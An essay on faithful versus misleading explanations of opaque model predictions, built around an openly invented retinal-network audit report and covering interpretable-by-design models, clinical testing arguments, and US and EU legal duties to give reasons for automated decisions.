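An audit produces far more numbers than a patient can use, and when cutting them down, it is tempting to go back to the simple sentence about the optic disc. The report below shows how to avoid that. Its network, clinics and figures are invented, and it assumes that nobody has yet measured how the small veins fork.

| Part of the report | Statement | How the developer checked it |
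|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Female, 93%. Of 100 photographs with a score near this, about 93 are of women. | Compared scores with recorded sex for 4,000 people, half of them women, at two clinics that supplied no training data |
| Accuracy | Shown one woman's eye and one man's, the network gives the woman's the higher score 96 times in 100. | Used the same 4,000 people |
| Named features | Few vessel branches and a pale ring around the optic disc raised your score slightly. With an average man's branches and ring, it would be 88%. | Edited your photograph and ran the network again |
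| How far they go | Those two measurements alone would sort 63 pairs in 100 correctly. | Built a predictor from the two measurements |
| Unnamed pattern | Your score depended more on fine detail along the small veins, which nobody can yet describe. Blurring it lowers the score to 58%. The enclosed sheet has 12 photographs with a strong pattern and 12 with a weak one. | Blurred equal areas elsewhere, which never took the score below 89% |
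| Ruled out | The shape of the disc, overall colour, camera, clinic and age do not explain the score. | Edited the disc and the colour; compared men and women of the same age with the same camera and clinic |
| Not ruled out | The length of the eyeball might explain it. | Has no measurements of this |
| Known failures | With a damaged fovea, the network is right for 70% of people instead of 90%. With the disc out of the frame, it does no better than guessing. | Tested these groups separately |
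| Other networks | Four of five networks trained in the same way rely on the small veins. The fifth relies mostly on the disc. | Repeated the blurring on all five |

The branches and the ring recover 13 of the network's 46 points above guessing, or 28%. The drops of 5 and 35 points in the patient's own score are not shares of the 93%, because features can work together and the edits may overlap.

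For comparison, a fluent but unfaithful report might read:

> The network classified this eye as female with 93% confidence. It detected the slightly oval optic disc and fine vessels typical of women, which reflect oestrogen's effect on the eye. The heat map confirms that it focused on the disc, in line with published research.

Most people would probably prefer this explanation because it is short, gives a reason and includes a heat map. But the shape of the disc played no part in the network's output. The map is bright at the disc only because the veins fork at its edge, and published research on eyes does not establish what this network used.

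### What people could do with each report

A woman who receives either report learns little about herself, since she already knew her sex. A man with the same score learns from the illustrative report that about 7 in 100 people with this score are men, and that the network often fails on eyes with a damaged fovea, like his. After reading the fluent report, he might instead go to a doctor to ask about his hormones. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A list of features, for example, doesn't tell this patient whether he should worry, which is mainly what he needs to know.

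His doctor may have a more practical use for the prediction. If the record belongs to a man and the network outputs "female, 93%", the clinic may have filed somebody else's photograph under his name. With the fluent report, the doctor might see that the disc is round, dismiss the prediction, and miss the mix-up because of a feature the network never used. With the other report, the doctor would check whether the fovea is healthy and the disc is in the frame. If so, the doctor would have good reason to check the label.

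The doctor also needs to know whom the developer tested. The 93% holds where half the patients are women. At a clinic where only one patient in ten is a woman, the odds that a photograph with this score shows a woman would be

(0.93 / 0.07) × (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 1.48

which is a probability of about 60%. (This assumes that the network scores men and women there as it did in the test.) A report that gives only "93% confidence" leaves the doctor no way to make this correction.

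An auditor could test either report. Editing the disc would quickly show that the fluent report is false, since the score would hardly move. The illustrative report is easier to audit because it lists the edits to repeat and the scores to expect. If blurring the small veins now gives 85% instead of the reported 58%, somebody has probably retrained the network or changed the camera.

### Should anyone use a model like this?

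Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm, and that developers should instead build models that people can understand. One reason is that an explanation can't agree with a black box everywhere, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box.

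*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a few mistakes don't matter. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and says most people do not even try.

Unnoticed features are a hard case for this advice. People can build an interpretable model only from features that somebody has found. For the retina, the best such formula has an AUC of 0.80, while the networks reach 0.97. Rudin could correctly reply that researchers have spent far less effort on the formula than on the networks. A serious attempt to close the gap might also be the best way to find the missing feature, but it wouldn't help a clinic that has to choose a model this year.

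The position has become stronger since then. In February 2026 the AI company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers that its developers designed to be interpretable from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled over a trillion words and word fragments with more than 33,000 concepts, then trained the model to use those concepts. Near the end of the network, the score ℓ for each possible output is a plain sum:

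ℓ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ

Each φ is one concept's contribution, and ρ is the residual, which no concept accounts for. A retinal network could have the same design. An output of 93% corresponds to a score of ln(0.93 / 0.07) ≈ 2.59. If vessel branches contributed 0.4 and the ring 0.3, the residual would be 1.89. The named features alone would have given a score of 0.7, or an output of 67%. The patient could then learn that something unnamed had raised the output from 67% to 93%.

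A sum like this is not enough by itself. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable only if its training produces all of the following:

- The variables in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- The stated contributions predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when somebody changes those variables.
- The changes are of a kind that the model met in training.
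- The human description of each variable is accurate.
- The described variables account for at least a set fraction of the output, and the explanation reports the residual.

Hiding part of an input is a better test of that part's influence if the model was trained on inputs with parts hidden. When Dieck and colleagues covered parts of a retina with a grey square, their network may have reacted partly to the square itself, which it had not been trained on. Steerling-8B learned by filling in blanked-out words, so blanking out a word to test its influence does not cause the same problem. A developer of a retinal network could get a similar benefit by including photographs with blurred patches in the training data.

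Interpretability also reduced performance less than many people assume. In experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the concepts lowered performance by about the same small amount at every scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The unnoticed feature still has no name, because Madsen and colleagues define a concept as something a person can recognise. The feature must either go into the residual, which is honest if somebody reports it, or leak into a named concept, which is not honest. The sum also covers only the last step of the calculation, so it can show how much a concept such as "sports" contributed, but not how the earlier layers identified the text as being about sports. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

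### When two honest reports disagree

Madsen and colleagues raise another problem, which even a perfect explanation of one model would not solve. Equally accurate models can work differently inside, so explanations of the same output can contradict each other. Suppose that the width of the forks matches the ovalness of the disc in every photograph a developer has. One network might learn to compute 2 × (width of forks) and another 2 × (ovalness of disc), and both would give the same output for every photograph. An honest report would name the forks for the first network and the disc for the second.

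The patient should hear about the network that the clinic used, so "What did the output depend on?" has a right answer. But chance in training may have decided which of the two networks the clinic got. Worse, a developer could train twenty networks and keep the one whose reasons sound most acceptable. Every report would then be faithful but would still mislead the patient about how firmly the data supported that reason. The illustrative report therefore includes a row about other networks.

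Madsen and colleagues propose fixing the list of concepts, the way of blanking out inputs and the additive form of the score before training begins. Explanations from different training runs then use the same terms. This makes disagreements easier to see but probably won't remove them, since one run could still give more weight to forks and another to discs.

### Aspirin, asthma and tested accuracy

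The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that where medicine understands causes poorly, people should care more about careful testing than about an explanation, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved the theory false.

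In a hypothetical example, a network detects 950 of 1,000 cases of a disease and an interpretable model detects 880, with equally many false alarms. Choosing the interpretable model means missing 70 more people. Anyone who makes that choice should be able to say what benefit justifies the missed diagnoses.

London proposed that regulators approve a system for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, after developers have tested it on varied data and compared it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' outcomes. A high AUC alone would not be enough. A system approved this way could acceptably explain a result as "a pattern I cannot name", and a false reason would add nothing.

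A case from research on pneumonia shows both the appeal of this view and its limits. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted a lower risk of dying of pneumonia for people with asthma than for other patients, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replied that the network was right about the risk under the care patients normally received, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needed intensive care.

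That is a good reply, but people could make it only because they knew the prediction involved asthma. If the network had relied on a pattern without a name, nobody would have thought of intensive care. A trial could still have revealed the harm, but only after some patients had suffered it. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a pattern in a photograph may disappear when the hospital buys a new camera. An unnamed pattern therefore needs more testing than a familiar one, and the testing has to continue after the clinic starts using the model.

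Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reached a similar recommendation by criticising the explanations. They argued that current methods were unlikely to give doctors trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They favoured thorough testing on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use. The heat map in the fluent report offers the kind of reassurance that worried them, because it looks the same whether the network is right or wrong about this patient.

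This criticism applies only partly to the illustrative report, because its main claims come from editing the patient's own photograph. Those claims are about one case, and anyone with the network can repeat the test. But the doctor still can't tell from them whether the prediction is right. The rows on accuracy and known failures are more useful for judging that than any of the rows on features, which is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommended.

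Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that explanations help guard against losing control of a system, and that clinical testing alone cannot provide this safeguard. Grote takes a practical view in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treating opacity as a problem to the extent that it stops people from making sure that a model works on new patients or from combining its output well with a doctor's judgement. By that standard, being unable to name the pattern a model relies on matters less than not knowing when that pattern fails.

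For a diagnosis that further tests can confirm, London's view seems mostly right. A patient with early glaucoma benefits from an accurate prediction even if nobody can explain it. But when a prediction leads to a refusal, such as being refused a loan, the person may want to correct a mistake in the data or argue that the reason is unfair. They can't do either if the reason is a pattern that nobody can name, however well tested it is. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with cases of this kind.

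### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, in *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

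Under the interpretation, a lender must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. In the terms used for the retina, the law requires the reason to be faithful to the model, but the feature doesn't have to reflect anything real about the applicant.

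Two honest reports can give different principal reasons for the same decision, because a lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with either the average of applicants who barely passed or the average of all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 12 | 20 |
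| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 33 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in length of residence (12 points) when compared with those who barely passed, but in age of automobile (15 points) when compared with all applicants. A lender with room for only one reason could truthfully give either.

The CFPB's sample forms for Regulation B list common reasons, such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided". The regulation doesn't let a lender tick whichever reason is nearest to what its model used, as a reporter might settle for the optic disc. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) quotes the passage under which a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". It also quotes the rule that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

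"A pattern without a name" would therefore almost certainly fail, because it is no more specific than "your score was too low" and gives the applicant no way to find an error. Many lenders can avoid the problem because their models take named variables such as income and missed payments. The lender can name these variables even if the model combines them in a way that nobody has noticed. The problem becomes serious if a network reads something like the raw sequence of a person's card payments. An odd reason such as "the timing of your payments at petrol stations" would probably pass if it was true, but "something about your payments" would be too vague.

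Under the 2022 document, Circular 2022-03, a lender may not use a model for these decisions if it is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau added that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) says that lenders using AI can't rely on the reasons listed in the sample forms when those are not the actual reasons.

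The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day while reviewing its guidance. The formal notice is the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

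The duty that the circulars explained comes from the Act and Regulation B, which remain in force. The official interpretation still contains the automobile example. But lenders no longer have the bureau's plain statement that complexity is no excuse.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message on May 5, 2026. This is unconfirmed, and Liput may have confused it with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and description.

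Regulation B changed in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three amendments, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One still matters for unnoticed features because it removed the "effects test", which let people challenge a neutral-looking practice for disadvantaging a protected group. If a pattern in card payments happened to track an applicant's sex, somebody could have challenged its effect under the old rule without understanding the pattern. Without the test, an accurate statement of reasons becomes more important for discovering such a pattern, but the statement is least likely to help when the pattern has no name.

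### What European law requires

European law puts more weight on whether the person can understand the explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check worked, and the dispute reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on February 27, 2025 (case C-203/22). The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

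The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. So a company could give someone the complete network, which would be perfectly faithful, and still break the law. The word "actually" should also rule out the optic disc story. If the company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

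An explanation that says only "pattern I cannot name" would probably fail this standard too, because it explains neither a procedure nor a principle. But the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by experiment even when it has no word for what the model detected. So a statement like the one about blurring the small veins, with example photographs, has a reasonable chance of being acceptable, although the Court had ordinary credit data in mind and did not consider a case like this.

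The right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. If a doctor weighs the retinal network's output along with other findings, the patient may not be able to invoke the right.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap, since it also applies when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A lender might have to explain, for instance, that the network's score decided the matter and a loan officer only confirmed it. The lender could explain this even if the score relied on a pattern no one can name. But if the score was decisive, "a pattern I cannot name" would poorly explain the main elements of the decision, and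 courts will have to decide whether it can ever be enough.

It has become less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for the relevant high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably applies already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission's proposal for the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. On that reading, people cannot rely on Article 86 in practice until December 2, 2027.

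Article 86 also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring for individuals and the triage of emergency patients. Ordinary diagnostic tools usually count as high-risk because they are medical devices, rather than because Annex III lists them. The patient who asked about "female, 93%" would therefore probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even after 2027.
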